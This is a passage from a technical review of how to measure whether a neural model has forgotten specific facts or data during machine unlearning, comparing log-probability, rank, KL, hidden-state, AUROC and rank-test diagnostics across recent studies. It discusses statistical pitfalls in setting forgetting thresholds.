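| Amnesiac | .767 | .278 | .087 | Never reached 90% |

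On the forget set, SCRUB moved the average in almost the same direction as retraining. But its CKA was .517, below the original model's .580, so unlearning made the arrangement of the individual images less like that in a model never trained on them. An average shift can miss this because movements in opposite directions cancel, as they can when hidden states are averaged over tokens.

Even the extra never-taught model had a cosine of only .543 on the retain set. There is little reason for retraining to move those hidden states in any particular direction, so random differences between training runs probably account for much of the shift. A low cosine on the retain set is therefore a warning only if it falls below the range for never-taught models, .44 to .65. SCRUB and SSD were far below that range, and their shifts pointed partly in the opposite direction from the shift caused by retraining.

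Comparing directions also requires the models to store information in similar hidden entries. Two networks that start from unrelated random weights can store the same information in different entries, so a cosine between them would mean little. In this experiment, the models started from weights pretrained on another image dataset, which probably kept their directions comparable. Sharing a base model probably does the same for never-taught language models and the original.

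Matching the direction of retraining did not prevent fast relearning. SSD had a forget-set cosine of .884, but it recovered the class sooner than any of the never-taught models, and with higher accuracy on the other classes. SCRUB had the best cosine and recovered fastest, although its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero in the process. Amnesiac matched retraining worst on the forget set and never reached 90 per cent accuracy. These are too few methods to establish a general relationship, but they show that a high shift cosine doesn't prove a class is gone.

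## How should readings on the forget set and the retain set be compared?

A log-probability shift of −1.5 on the forget set is encouraging if log-probabilities on the retain set barely changed, but not if they fell by the same amount. The table gives the desired reading for each measure, with values from the five-city example in brackets.

| Measure | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability shift | Near 0 | The never-taught model's shift (−1.49) |
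| Rank change | Near 0 | The never-taught model's rank change (+3) |
| KL divergence from the original | Near 0 | The never-taught model's KL from the original (0.94) |
| Hidden-state cosine | Near 1 in every layer | The cosine between the never-taught and original models at the same layer |

Model C, which overshoots the target, shows why the forget-set column never asks for the largest possible change.

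### Why the retain set may change too

The values in the retain-set column are approximate because a model never trained on the forget set also differs from the original on the retain set. Suppose the forget set contains a novelist's biography and the retain set contains a review of one of her books. A model never trained on the biography would probably give her name a slightly lower probability where it appears in the review. Models retrained with different random seeds also differ from one another.

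In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of reference can matter. They trained an image classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, then made it unlearn a random 5,000 of them. The next table gives the percentage of new test images each model classified correctly, with unlearning done by their best-balanced method.

| Class | Original | Unlearned | Never-taught |
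|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 78.3 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| Deer | 89.3 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| All ten classes | 89.9 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

The unlearned model's largest drop from the original was 9.4 points, on cats. But the never-taught model was even worse at recognising cats, so that drop is not evidence against the unlearning method. The unlearned model's largest shortfall against the never-taught model was 3 points, on deer. The never-taught model trained for 35 passes through the data and the original for 50, so some of the gap between those two models may come from the shorter training.

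### Near neighbours and unrelated text

An average over the whole retain set can hide damage to a small part of it. Retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones are the natural ones to check separately, since the model may use the same weights for both. For the birth-city facts, these could be facts about other invented people with similar names or professions.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues chose such examples automatically. For each forgotten image, they found the retained image of the same class whose embedding in the original model had the highest cosine similarity to the forgotten image's embedding. After removing duplicates, they had 4,575 retained neighbours.

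In ten of eleven experiments, the neighbours lost less accuracy, relative to the never-taught model, than the retain set as a whole. With the standard method, the neighbours lost 0.31 points and the full retain set lost 0.49. The researchers suggest that neighbours tend to sit among many similar images, so the fine-tuning that ends the procedure can easily restore them, while the full retain set includes more unusual images. These differences are small and come from one image classifier, but they are a good reason to test unusual retained examples as well as neighbours.

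To check for wider damage, researchers often measure perplexity on text unrelated to the forget set. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts about musicians from nine language models. Perplexity on unrelated text changed by between −0.5 and +1.4 per cent. A rise of 1.4 per cent corresponds to an average log-probability shift of only −0.014 nats per token.

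That average obscured some of the damage. Mahmood and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 4.5 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and by 3.9 points on a test of social reasoning. It changed by about half a point or less on six other benchmarks.

### Traces on unrelated prompts

*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* tested whether unlearning detectably changes a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. The researchers used RMU or NPO to make four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters unlearn hazardous knowledge. They then trained small classifiers to tell the original model from the unlearned one. Half of the training prompts were about hazardous topics and half came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

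After NPO on Zephyr-7B, a classifier that saw only the text of the replies was right 99 to 100 per cent of the time, even on new, unrelated prompts. The researchers attribute this to visibly worse replies, so the trace here indicates real damage.

RMU was harder to detect from the text. On MMLU questions, detection accuracy was 54 per cent for Zephyr-7B, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but 96 per cent for Yi-34B. Yet the perplexity of Yi's MMLU replies, measured with GPT-2, had indistinguishable distributions before and after unlearning.

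Hidden states revealed the change much more reliably. On an equal mix of hazardous and unrelated prompts, classifiers trained on the last-layer states were at least 98 per cent accurate for all four models after RMU. The classifier for Zephyr-7B also recognised the unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B about 99 per cent of the time, which suggests that RMU leaves a similar trace in different models. However, a classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing on the other three.

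The changes on unrelated prompts differ in kind, not only in strength, from the changes on hazardous ones. A text classifier trained only on Yi-34B's replies to hazardous prompts was 92 per cent accurate on new prompts of that kind but 61 per cent accurate on MMLU. A measure chosen because it responds strongly on the forget set may therefore miss changes elsewhere.

A detectable change is not necessarily harmful, because a classifier can learn to recognise a harmless change in wording. A model that was never taught the material might also be distinguishable from the original. These results mainly show that a retain-set average near zero does not mean the model is unchanged.

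### Subtracting the change on facts no model was taught

Another useful comparison set contains facts that neither the original model nor the never-taught model saw in training, such as the birth cities of a new group of invented people. The original model can only guess these cities, so if the listed ones become less likely after unlearning, forgetting can't be the reason.

In this made-up example, there are twelve possible cities. As a side effect of unlearning, the model now starts 40 per cent of its replies about unfamiliar people with a refusal.

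| Facts | Probability of the listed city before | Probability after | Log-probability shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | .80 | .12 | −1.90 |
| Retain set | .80 | .76 | −0.05 |
| Taught to no model | .083 | .050 | −0.51 |

Subtracting the shift on facts taught to no model from the forget-set shift leaves the part specific to the forgotten facts:

−1.90 − (−0.51) = −1.39

With twelve equally likely cities, the target shift is −2.26. The raw shift of −1.90 is only 0.36 nats short of this, but the specific shift is 0.87 nats short. Only 60 per cent of the replies start with a city, and among those the right city has a probability of .12/.60 = .20, more than twice the guessing level of .083. Its probability across all replies is .12, which makes the model seem closer to guessing than it is.

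Measurements on the retain set would not have revealed this problem, because the shift there is close to zero. Training on the retain set stops the model from refusing questions about the people in it, but nothing prevents refusals about people the model has never encountered.

The subtraction assumes that general damage lowers the log-probability of known and unknown facts by the same amount, which may be wrong. Suppose unlearning makes the model less confident by halving all its logits. A city with probability .80 would become less likely, but twelve equally likely cities would stay at 1/12 each, so the subtraction would count all the lost confidence as forgetting. The retain set would reveal this if the model became less confident in its answers there too. It is best to report the shift on all three sets as well as the result of the subtraction.

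### Looking at individual examples

A mean shift of −0.05 nats on the retain set can result from very different outcomes. All 1,000 facts may have become about 5 per cent less likely, which few users would notice. Or 990 may not have changed while ten lost 5 nats each, falling from a probability of .80 to about .005. A histogram, or the shift of the worst-affected 1 per cent, would distinguish the two.

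Individual scores also show how much the two sets overlap. If the mean log-probability shift is −3 on the forget set and −1 on the retain set, the log-probability of every forget-set fact may have dropped more than that of every retain-set fact, or a few very large drops may account for the whole difference. AUROC measures this overlap, using the size of each example's change as its score.

Tiwary and colleagues use this AUROC to measure what they call auditability, meaning whether a provider can produce evidence that it processed a deletion request. Besides their log-probability gap, they calculate three scores for each example: KL divergence from the original model to the unlearned one, Jensen–Shannon divergence and the increase in entropy.

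The AUROC reported for each method comes from whichever of the four scores best separates the forget set from the retain set. Choosing the best of four makes the weaker results look slightly better than they are.

Eleven unlearning methods were tested on how well the forget set could be separated from the retain set afterwards. When the methods were used to make Llama 3.1 8B forget 10 per cent of TOFU, eight scored .999 or 1.000, and the average was .944. The sets were harder to separate on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, where Llama 2 7B averaged .85 on news and .81 on books. The forget and retain texts in MUSE share many names, phrases and themes.

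The next table compares the AUROC with each model's remaining recall. Recall is the share of important words in the correct answer, excluding those already in the question, that appear in the model's reply.

| Method and forget set | Forget-set recall | Retain-set recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 5% of TOFU | .976 | .991 | .697 |
| Gradient ascent, 10% of TOFU | .255 | .278 | .623 |
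| RMU, MUSE books | .005 | .000 | .529 |
| Gradient difference, 10% of TOFU | .032 | .016 | .968 |
| NPO, 10% of TOFU | .128 | .604 | 1.000 |
| RMU, 10% of TOFU | .031 | .993 | .999 |

AUROC can be low because the model has forgotten very little or because unlearning has damaged it about equally on the forget and retain sets. On 5 per cent of TOFU, gradient ascent barely made the model forget anything. On 10 per cent, it damaged the model about equally on both sets, as did RMU on the MUSE books, where the model lost nearly everything.

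Judging by the recall figures, separation was low probably because training either changed the model too little or damaged everything. Tiwary and colleagues argue instead that the affected methods don't directly constrain the probability of forget-set answers and so leave no measurable gap. That can't explain the result for gradient ascent, which directly lowers that probability. RMU also separated the TOFU sets almost perfectly, even though it trains hidden states instead.

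AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the retain set is damaged. If every retain-set answer lost 9 nats and every forget-set answer lost 10, the AUROC would be 1. Gradient difference comes close to this, with an AUROC of .968 even though the model lost almost all of its retain-set answers.

A score can also separate the two sets in the opposite direction from the one expected. For gradient difference on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 1.0 for the fall in log-probability and for both divergences, but 0.0 for the increase in entropy. An AUROC of 0.0 is also perfect separation, with entropy rising less, or falling further, on every forget-set example than on any retain-set example. This may be because the model had become confident of some repeated, meaningless token, since Tiwary and colleagues found that gradient difference often made models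 repeat themselves on forget-set questions.

A provider can also train a model to score well on this audit. The researchers' own method, GapWiden, continues training until the log-probability of the correct forget-set answers has fallen by about 6 nats per token, making each token roughly 400 times less likely, while keeping log-probabilities on the retain set steady. With GapWiden, gradient ascent's AUROC on 10 per cent of TOFU rose from .623 to 1.000.

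In the complete system, however, the original model writes the replies, and the unlearned model only helps decide which drafts to reject. The system can therefore get a perfect separation score while still containing everything the original model learned. The score is evidence that the provider treated the two sets differently, which may be useful to someone who asked for deletion, but not that anything was removed.

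### When the measures disagree

The four measures often seem to conflict when applied to the same model. The table lists common combinations of readings on the forget set and possible explanations for each.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability down, rank unchanged | Training stopped too early; the model lost confidence in general; the answer is easy to guess | The shift on the retain set; the answer's rank in a never-taught model |
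| Large KL from the original, rank unchanged | The answer lost most of its probability but still leads; other words in the reply changed; the original never ranked the answer first | The log-probability shift and original rank at the first token of the fact |
| Rank far down, early-layer cosine near 1 | The early layers still encode the fact; training erased it from a later layer; a component common to all inputs keeps the cosine high | Centred cosines; a relearning test |
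| Low cosine, rank unchanged | Later layers undo the change; the change doesn't affect this answer; the low value comes from another token position | CKA; the cosine at the last token and last layer |
| Similar movement on both sets | General damage; a change in the style of every reply; overlapping content in the two sets | Unrelated text; facts taught to no model |

A general loss of confidence can lower an answer's log-probability without changing its rank. In the five-city example, halving all the logits lowers Lisbon's probability from .80 to .51 and leaves every city's rank the same, but the model has lost nothing specific to Lisbon. If the log-probabilities of retained answers fall similarly, a general loss of confidence is a likelier explanation than partial forgetting of the fact.

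A large KL with an unchanged rank usually means that the answer lost a lot of probability. If Lisbon stayed at .80, the other tokens would share only .20, and their relative probabilities would have to diverge by 5 nats to produce a KL of 1. In the earlier example, where Lisbon fell to .01 but still ranked first, KL would exceed 3.5. When the log-probability shift at the answer is small, the KL probably comes from other positions, such as a new opening phrase.

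The results in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* suggest how a model can keep its answer even when the hidden-state cosine is low. After RMU, the middle-layer hidden states for MMLU questions shifted along their direction of greatest variation, but no such shift appeared along the equivalent direction in the last layer. The later layers had evidently weakened the change or spread it across other directions, where classifiers could still find it. A low cosine in a middle layer can therefore greatly overstate the effect on the answer.

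Naming each pattern can make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Mahmood and colleagues sort their models by how often they mention the forgotten musician and by a ratio that reflects the name's probability in the first steps of a reply. If a model mentions the name in at most 5 per cent of replies, they call a ratio below 1 "true erasure" and one above 1 "obfuscation". An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model never gave the name but had a ratio of 6.19, which is good evidence that it still had some of the information.

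A low ratio is much weaker evidence of erasure. The training directly penalises the name's tokens, so it could suppress the name at the output without removing what the hidden states encode. The researchers also ran each model only once and did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back. They describe the categories as a heuristic and apply them inconsistently. In one experiment, they classify a model as obfuscating although its ratio is 0.098, far below their cutoff.

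## How can a threshold for incomplete forgetting be justified?

Developers have three main ways to set a threshold for deciding whether a model has forgotten enough. A fixed cutoff applies the same number to every model and fact, for example by requiring each answer to lose at least 1 nat of log-probability. A relative cutoff sets a maximum distance from a model that was never taught the facts. A developer can also test statistically whether the unlearned model still predicts the forget-set facts better than similar facts it was never taught.

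Fixed and relative cutoffs can give opposite results. In the five-city example, model A fails a fixed cutoff that requires a drop of at least 1 nat, because its shift is −0.69, while model C passes with a shift of −6.68. If the cutoff instead requires a model to be within 1 nat of the never-taught model, A passes at 0.80 nats away and C fails at 5.19.

### Fixed cutoffs

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, express several common tests of unlearning as a requirement that an average score on the forget set be at most some number ε. The score can be, for instance, the negative of the model's loss or the KL divergence from a never-taught model. The formulas don't specify ε, so the choice of value needs a separate justification. So do the entropy cutoff of 5.0 in *Exclusive Unlearning*, the warning rule for rank changes, and a drift ratio of 1.5 that Kaleem found unreliable.

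A model that meets a cutoff on the forget set may fail it on related text. Jia and colleagues used NPO and RMU to make three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters unlearn a fantasy novel, toxic comments or text relevant to biological weapons. They then generated related text by fine-tuning each model lightly on the forget set, sampling sentences that had become more likely, and altering them until their embeddings were far from the originals. In 61.1 per cent of comparisons, the mean scores on the forget set and the generated text differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the generated text usually seemed less forgotten. Without a model that was never taught the material, it is hard to tell whether this difference reflects incomplete forgetting, because such a model might also predict the generated text more easily.

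### Trying a cutoff on models with a known history

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung tested several thresholds on models whose training they controlled. They used nine base models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and ran each with five random seeds, which gave 45 combinations they call cells. In each cell, they taught the base model four invented facts for the forget set and four for the retain set, mixed with text from Wikipedia.

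Teaching the original model both the forget set and the retain set made the task realistic. If it had learned only the forget set, a developer could unlearn that set perfectly by going back to the base model. Here, going back would also remove what the model learned from the retain set.

Yang and Yeung then produced 820 unlearned models, 16 or 20 per cell. They used gradient ascent, NPO, and methods meant to restore the base model's predictions on the forget set, for example by subtracting the weight change that learning only those facts would cause.

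Their results are losses, or negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means a more likely answer. To get a certificate, an unlearned model first had to meet three conditions:

1. It passes a rank test for leftover knowledge of the forget set, explained below.
2. Its loss on the retain-set facts is at most 0.5 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about .61.
3. After fine-tuning on the forget set again, its KL divergence to the original model is at most 0.5 nats on retain-set facts and ordinary text. The idea is that a model restored to its earlier state should return to the original when it relearns the facts, whereas damage from unlearning should persist.

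Only 3 of the 820 models met all three conditions, but this is not strong evidence against the unlearning methods, because the never-taught model did hardly better. It met the retain limit in 11 of 45 cells, the relearning limit in 7, and all three conditions in 1. The original model, without any unlearning, met the retain limit in only 4 cells.

The retain limit was too strict because the original model had never learned the facts that well. Its median loss on them was 1.20 nats, a probability of about .30. The relearning limit was flawed because extra training changes a model even if it already knows the facts. Fine-tuning the original model on the forget set moved it a median of 0.92 nats from its own earlier predictions, and the distance tended to grow with the number of training steps. With 15 steps, three of the five families stayed below 0.5 nats. So whether a model passed depended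 partly on how long the test trained it.

Developers can catch such mistakes by first trying a cutoff on the original and never-taught models. *RULER* (2026), which proposes tests based on a model's internal representations, includes a check of this kind. One of its scores compares how records are represented in the tested model and in a never-taught model. The score is zero when the forget-set records match as closely as the retained records do. Comparisons between independently retrained models confirm that a score of zero is achievable.

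### How much retrained models differ

A relative cutoff needs a margin because losses differ even between two never-taught models. Training in 16-bit precision can give slightly different results each time. Yang and Yeung retrained the never-taught model three times in one cell from each family and took the 90th percentile of the fact-by-fact differences in loss. The median of this percentile across the five families was 0.93 nats, a factor of 2.5 in probability. It ranged from 0.82 nats in the most consistent family to 2.92 nats (a factor of about 19 in probability) in the least consistent.

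Yang and Yeung replaced their fixed limits with relative ones, using each family's own margin. An unlearned model still had to pass the rank test. Its median loss change on the forget set could differ from the never-taught model's by no more than the margin, and its other two scores could be only slightly worse than the original model's. With these limits, 38 of the 820 models passed, in 15 of the 45 cells.

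However, 29 of those 38 belonged to the Qwen family, whose margin was 2.92 nats. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest margin, 0.82 nats, to every family, only 4 models passed. A margin based on retraining noise makes the test easiest to pass for families whose retraining results vary most. Three retrainings per family are also too few to estimate that noise well.

*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), a study of image retrieval, shows why it helps to measure the variation instead of deriving it from theory. Its test for leftover memory compares a model with reference models that never saw the forgotten images. The theory assumes that the reference models are statistically interchangeable, so their scores should vary very little. The measured standard deviation was 0.085, which is 5.8 times the predicted value. The study therefore treats only a change of about 0.17, or two standard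 deviations, as detectable. The score of a model built to leak the forgotten data changed by 0.40, well above this threshold. A threshold based on the theoretical spread would have flagged many models that had never seen the images.

Kaleem used AUROC to compare never-taught models with one another. On GPT-2 Small, the values were between 0.44 and 0.56 for every diagnostic. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the log-probability of the answer was among the noisier diagnostics, with values ranging from 0.37 to 0.63. An unlearned Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.40 on this measure would therefore be indistinguishable from another never-taught model. The actual unlearned models scored between 0.10 and 0.17, well outside that range.

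The original model varies with its random seed too. Researchers often train one original model and run the unlearning method on it several times. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) recommends repeating the original training as well, since a method may work better on one original model than on another.

### A rank test against facts never taught

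Without a never-taught model, a developer can still compare the forget set with facts that no model learned. The previous section did this by subtracting average log-probability shifts. Yang and Yeung compare the order of individual facts instead:

1. Invent 16 facts of the same kind as the forget-set facts and keep them out of all training.
2. Measure the unlearned model's loss on each fact from both groups, averaged over wordings that did not appear in training, and subtract the base model's loss on the same fact.
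3. Sort the resulting loss changes from lowest to highest.
4. Apply a one-sided Mann–Whitney test. It gives the probability that the forget-set facts would rank at least this low if the two groups came from the same distribution.
5. Reject the unlearned model if this probability is low enough, after correcting for the number of unlearned models in the cell.

Low ranks for the forget-set facts mean the model predicts them better than it should. General damage to the model tends to raise the losses of both groups, so it doesn't automatically help the model pass.

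The subtraction in step 2 allows for the fact that some answers are easier to guess than others. It has to use the base model and not the original, as this made-up example shows:

| | Forget-set fact | Never-taught fact |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's loss | 8 | 8 |
| Original model's loss | 1 | 8 |
| Unlearned model's loss | 5 | 8 |
| Change from base model | −3 | 0 |
| Change from original model | +4 | 0 |

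The unlearned model would pass a comparison with the original, because its loss on the forget-set fact rose by 4 nats while its loss on the other fact stayed the same. But it still predicts the forget-set fact 3 nats better than the base model does, so it has clearly kept some knowledge.

### How many facts the test needs

If a model treats the two groups alike, every arrangement of them in the sorted list is equally likely. With m forget-set facts and n never-taught facts, the number of arrangements is

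(m + n)! / (m! n!)

When four forget-set facts are ranked together with four other facts, the forget-set facts can occupy 70 different combinations of places. The strongest possible evidence of leftover knowledge is that they take the four lowest places, which has a probability of 1/70, or .014, if all combinations are equally likely.

That would be enough to reject a single model at the usual .05 level. But some cells had 20 unlearned models, and testing many models increases the risk of rejecting one by chance. Yang and Yeung correct for this with Holm's method, which requires the lowest probability in such a cell to be at most .05/20, or 1 in 400. Only 70 arrangements can't produce a probability that low, so the test could not reject any model in the cell, however much it had retained.

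| Forget-set facts | Never-taught facts | Arrangements | Lowest possible p-value | Can reject one of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | .0143 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 330 | .0030 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | .0020 | Yes |
| 6 | 6 | 924 | .0011 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | .0002 | Yes |

The test rejected none of the 820 unlearned models when it used 4 never-taught facts, but it rejected 498 when it used 16. The first result alone could be mistaken for evidence that every method worked.

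Never-taught facts are easy to add because the models only have to score them, while adding forget-set facts means retraining the original model on different data. A developer who tests just one model needs only three facts of each kind, which give the required 20 arrangements. But this only makes a rejection possible, and with so few facts the test can still miss a small amount of leftover knowledge.

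### What a pass means

Yang and Yeung checked the rank test on models with known histories, using wordings they had set aside and scored only once. The original model failed the test in all 45 cells, and the never-taught model passed in 44. The test is therefore a sound minimum requirement, at least for invented facts in small models.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. The test detects only losses that are too low, so an over-suppressed model passes easily. Among the 322 unlearned models that passed, the median absolute gap between the two groups' loss changes was 1.93 nats, about twice the typical difference between retrainings.

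A developer needs an equivalence test to show that a model is close to the never-taught level. The developer starts by assuming that the gap is larger than a chosen margin, then checks whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. With a margin of 0.93 nats, only 28 per cent of the models that passed the rank test were equivalent to never-taught models. Yang and Yeung also found that deliberate suppression can defeat tests that use only a model's outputs.

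### Old and new wordings

Yang and Yeung also looked at unlearned models with a low KL divergence to the never-taught model on the wordings used in training, which many researchers would count as success. On new wordings, these models' losses on the forget-set facts were on average 2.82 nats below the never-taught model's (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), so the correct answers were about 17 times as likely as they should have been. The models had changed their predictions for the training wordings but kept much of the knowledge.

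This result is the opposite of what Kaleem found, which was that unlearned models over-suppressed the forgotten answers, although Kaleem cites it as the same phenomenon. In Yang and Yeung's study, "below" refers to the loss, so the answer was more likely, and they describe the result as residual knowledge. Kaleem seems to have read the number as a log-probability.

Kaleem's own measurements don't depend on the citation, so they remain good evidence of over-suppression in the models tested, but the 2.82 nats can't serve as independent support for them. A separate comparison in Yang and Yeung's study would be better support, because gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on the forget set far above the never-taught model's.

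### Facts that the model can work out

The rank test also assumes that the never-taught facts are about as hard to guess as the forget-set facts. This was false when Yang and Yeung applied the test to Phi-1.5 models that had unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU. TOFU answers are easy to predict from their style, so even the never-taught model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forget set. The loss was about 8 nats on the new questions and answers that served as the never-taught facts. The test rejected all 16 unlearned models in each of three runs. No realistic amount of forgetting would have let them pass, so we can't infer from these rejections how well they had forgotten.

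Yang and Yeung prove that this limit applies to any threshold set without a never-taught model. Suppose the forget set gives a novelist's birthplace as Lisbon. In one case, nothing in the retain set helps with the question. In another, the retain set includes an interview about her childhood in Lisbon. The original model might know the answer equally well in both cases, and its loss on never-taught facts might also be the same. But a never-taught model would give Lisbon a much higher probability in the second case. If all the available measurements are identical, no formula based on them can produce the right threshold for both.

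A developer can estimate how much the retain set reveals about a fact by putting the relevant retained text in the base model's prompt and asking for the fact. If the base model then predicts the answer almost as well as the original model does, a never-taught model could probably infer it too. Yang and Yeung used this method on invented facts to estimate the gap in loss between the never-taught and original models, varying how many of the answers the retain set implied. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gaps, but were off by 1.7 nats on average. They are accurate enough to identify facts that are easy to infer, but too rough to set a cutoff, because retrainings typically differ by less than 1 nat.

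### Invented facts and base models as substitutes

Invented facts can also show what a model's predictions look like when it doesn't know the answer. *What Should LLMs Forget* found that the original model's entropy at the tokens carrying a fact was substantially higher for invented facts than for memorised ones. The paper uses this difference as a reason to raise entropy on the forget set. Its training loss keeps rewarding higher entropy even after the model reaches the level for invented facts, so the paper doesn't use that level as a threshold.

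Kaleem's results show how much such a baseline can matter. After one NPO run on GPT-2 Small, the log-probability of the correct birth city was 23.7 nats lower than in a never-taught model for people in the forget set, and 15.9 nats lower for 48 invented people whom no model had learned about. So about two thirds of the apparent over-suppression was general damage, and 7.8 nats were specific to the forget set. Perplexity on ordinary sentences, the usual check for damage, had risen by no more than 20 per cent and would not have revealed this.

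Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, replace the never-taught model with the base model and a correction. Their method uses the probabilities of the words that carry each answer:

1. Measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the base and unlearned models' probabilities on the forget set.
2. Do the same on similar questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. This estimates how far learning the retain set changes a model's predictions on unfamiliar questions.
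3. Subtract the second distance from the first, with a minimum of zero, and convert the result to a p-value. A high p-value counts as successful forgetting.

The following results are for Llama 2 7B after unlearning 10 per cent of TOFU. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, was the best of six methods.

| Model | p-value |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 × 10⁻³³ |
| Gradient ascent | 7.0 × 10⁻³¹ |
| SimNPO | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
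| Never-taught | 1.0 |

Miao and colleagues also report each p-value as a multiple of the original model's, which makes SimNPO seem about 1,400 times better than no unlearning. These multiples mean very little, because a p-value depends on the number of facts as well as the size of the difference. For Phi-1.5, the original model's p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 2 per cent of the data in the forget set and 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ with 20 per cent, although the model had forgotten nothing in either case.

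The distance also ignores direction, so a tiny p-value could come from either leftover knowledge or over-suppression. The never-taught models' p-values are suspiciously high, all between .90 and 1. If two sets of probabilities came from the same distribution, an ordinary test would give p-values spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. The correction therefore probably removes too much, which could hide a small amount of leftover knowledge.

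The method distinguishes the original model from never-taught models. In simulations with 100 different sets of comparison questions, its p-values for both nearly always matched those calculated with a real never-taught model. But these are the easiest models to distinguish, and a threshold has to work for models that fall between them.

### Judging from a single model

A more ambitious approach is to examine only the unlearned model. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to do this, part of an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. The organisers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on biographies of fictional actors, then applied five unlearning methods. Competitors had to decide whether each actor, or each fact about an actor, was retained, forgotten or never in the training data.

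In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli had the model write a short answer to each question and calculated statistics of its logits at every step, such as the mean, spread and entropy. They then trained a classifier on these statistics.

The competition's main score was macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. Each F1 score combines precision and recall. For the "forgotten" class, precision is the share of "forgotten" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of forgotten facts that receive that label.

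The classes were very uneven. For the classification task, the full dataset of 32,000 facts across four languages has 10,240 retained, 2,560 forgotten and 3,200 never-used facts, or 64, 16 and 20 per cent of those with a label. A classifier that always predicts "retained" has an F1 of .78 for that class and zero for the other two, for a macro-F1 of .26. One that guesses at random in proportion to the class sizes has a macro-F1 of about .33.

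| Classifier | Macro-F1, whole actors | Macro-F1, single facts |
|---|---|---|
| Always "retained" | .26 | .26 |
| Random, in proportion to class size | .33 | .33 |
| Berta and Cerquitelli, 1B model | .318 | .288 |
| Berta and Cerquitelli, 3B model | .328 | .284 |
| Winning team, 1B model | .343 | .335 |
| Winning team, 3B model | .356 | .334 |

Berta and Cerquitelli's classifier scored no better than random guessing. They conclude that patterns in a model's confidence are a useful signal because the classifier beat the official baseline, but that baseline scored only .27 to .29. Even the winning team, which also used hidden states, scored barely above random guessing.

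All the teams had much higher F1 scores for retained facts than for the other two classes. Savelli and colleagues suggest from this that retained facts are comparatively easy to identify, but the class sizes explain most of the difference. The winning team's F1 for retained facts was about .66, compared with .64 for random guessing and .78 for always answering "retained".

Despite these results, it may still be possible to detect what a model has forgotten from that model alone. At test time, the classifiers received the questions without the correct answers, so they couldn't measure the probability the model assigned to those answers. An auditor who knows the answers can measure it and compare forget-set facts with invented ones in the same model.

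## Do these diagnostics agree with tests of whether the knowledge remains?

Log-probability shift, rank change, KL divergence and hidden-state cosine all measure how much a model has changed. To test whether the knowledge remains, researchers mainly use linear probes, the logit lens, activation patching and relearning. They find out which diagnostics to trust by trying them on models whose training history they control.

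### Four tests for remaining knowledge

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as a person's birth city, from a hidden state. If it works on people who were not in its training data, the city can be recovered from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Testing on new people is essential because each hidden state has hundreds of numbers and there are only 48 people, so a probe could memorize any list of cities. Kaleem therefore scores each person only with probes trained without any prompts about that person. If a probe fails, the model may still store the city in a more complicated form.

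The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. This gives Lisbon's log-probability at that layer. The lens can miss a city that the layer encodes in directions the unembedding doesn't use.

Activation patching tests whether a model can use what a hidden state contains. Researchers run the original model on a question, replace its hidden state at one layer with the unlearned model's, and let the original compute the remaining layers. If the answer, Lisbon, stays likely, the unlearned model's hidden state may still carry the city. But the original's later layers might instead retrieve the city from the hidden states at the person's name, which were not replaced. Repeating the patch with a hidden state from a model that was never taught the fact helps rule this out.

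A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how fast the forgotten facts return. Fine-tuning on those facts could simply teach them again, so Kaleem fine-tunes on half of the forget-set people and measures the gain in accuracy on the other half. One invented person's birthplace doesn't help predict another's, so a model that was never taught these facts could improve on the other half only by luck. Kaleem also compares the gain with that from fine-tuning on people no model was taught about. A model that doesn't relearn the facts in this test might still relearn them with more training or different data.

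### Invented people and frozen layers

Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of twelve. The forget set has 48 of them and the retain set has 60. The other 48 are controls, and no model was trained on them. Each fact appears in six training sentences, and the test also uses new wordings. The models are GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and the larger Qwen3-0.6B-Base.

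The original models learned all the forget-set cities. The never-taught models trained for the same number of epochs without the forget-set people, and got 2 to 6 per cent of those people's cities right. To create models that must still hold the facts, Kaleem froze the first 9 or 11 of GPT-2's 12 layers during NPO, and the first 21 or 27 of Qwen3's 28.

To compare models that had forgotten equally well, Kaleem took the first checkpoint of each run that met three conditions:

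1. Accuracy on the forget set is at most 15 per cent.
2. Accuracy on the retain set is at least 80 per cent of the original model's.
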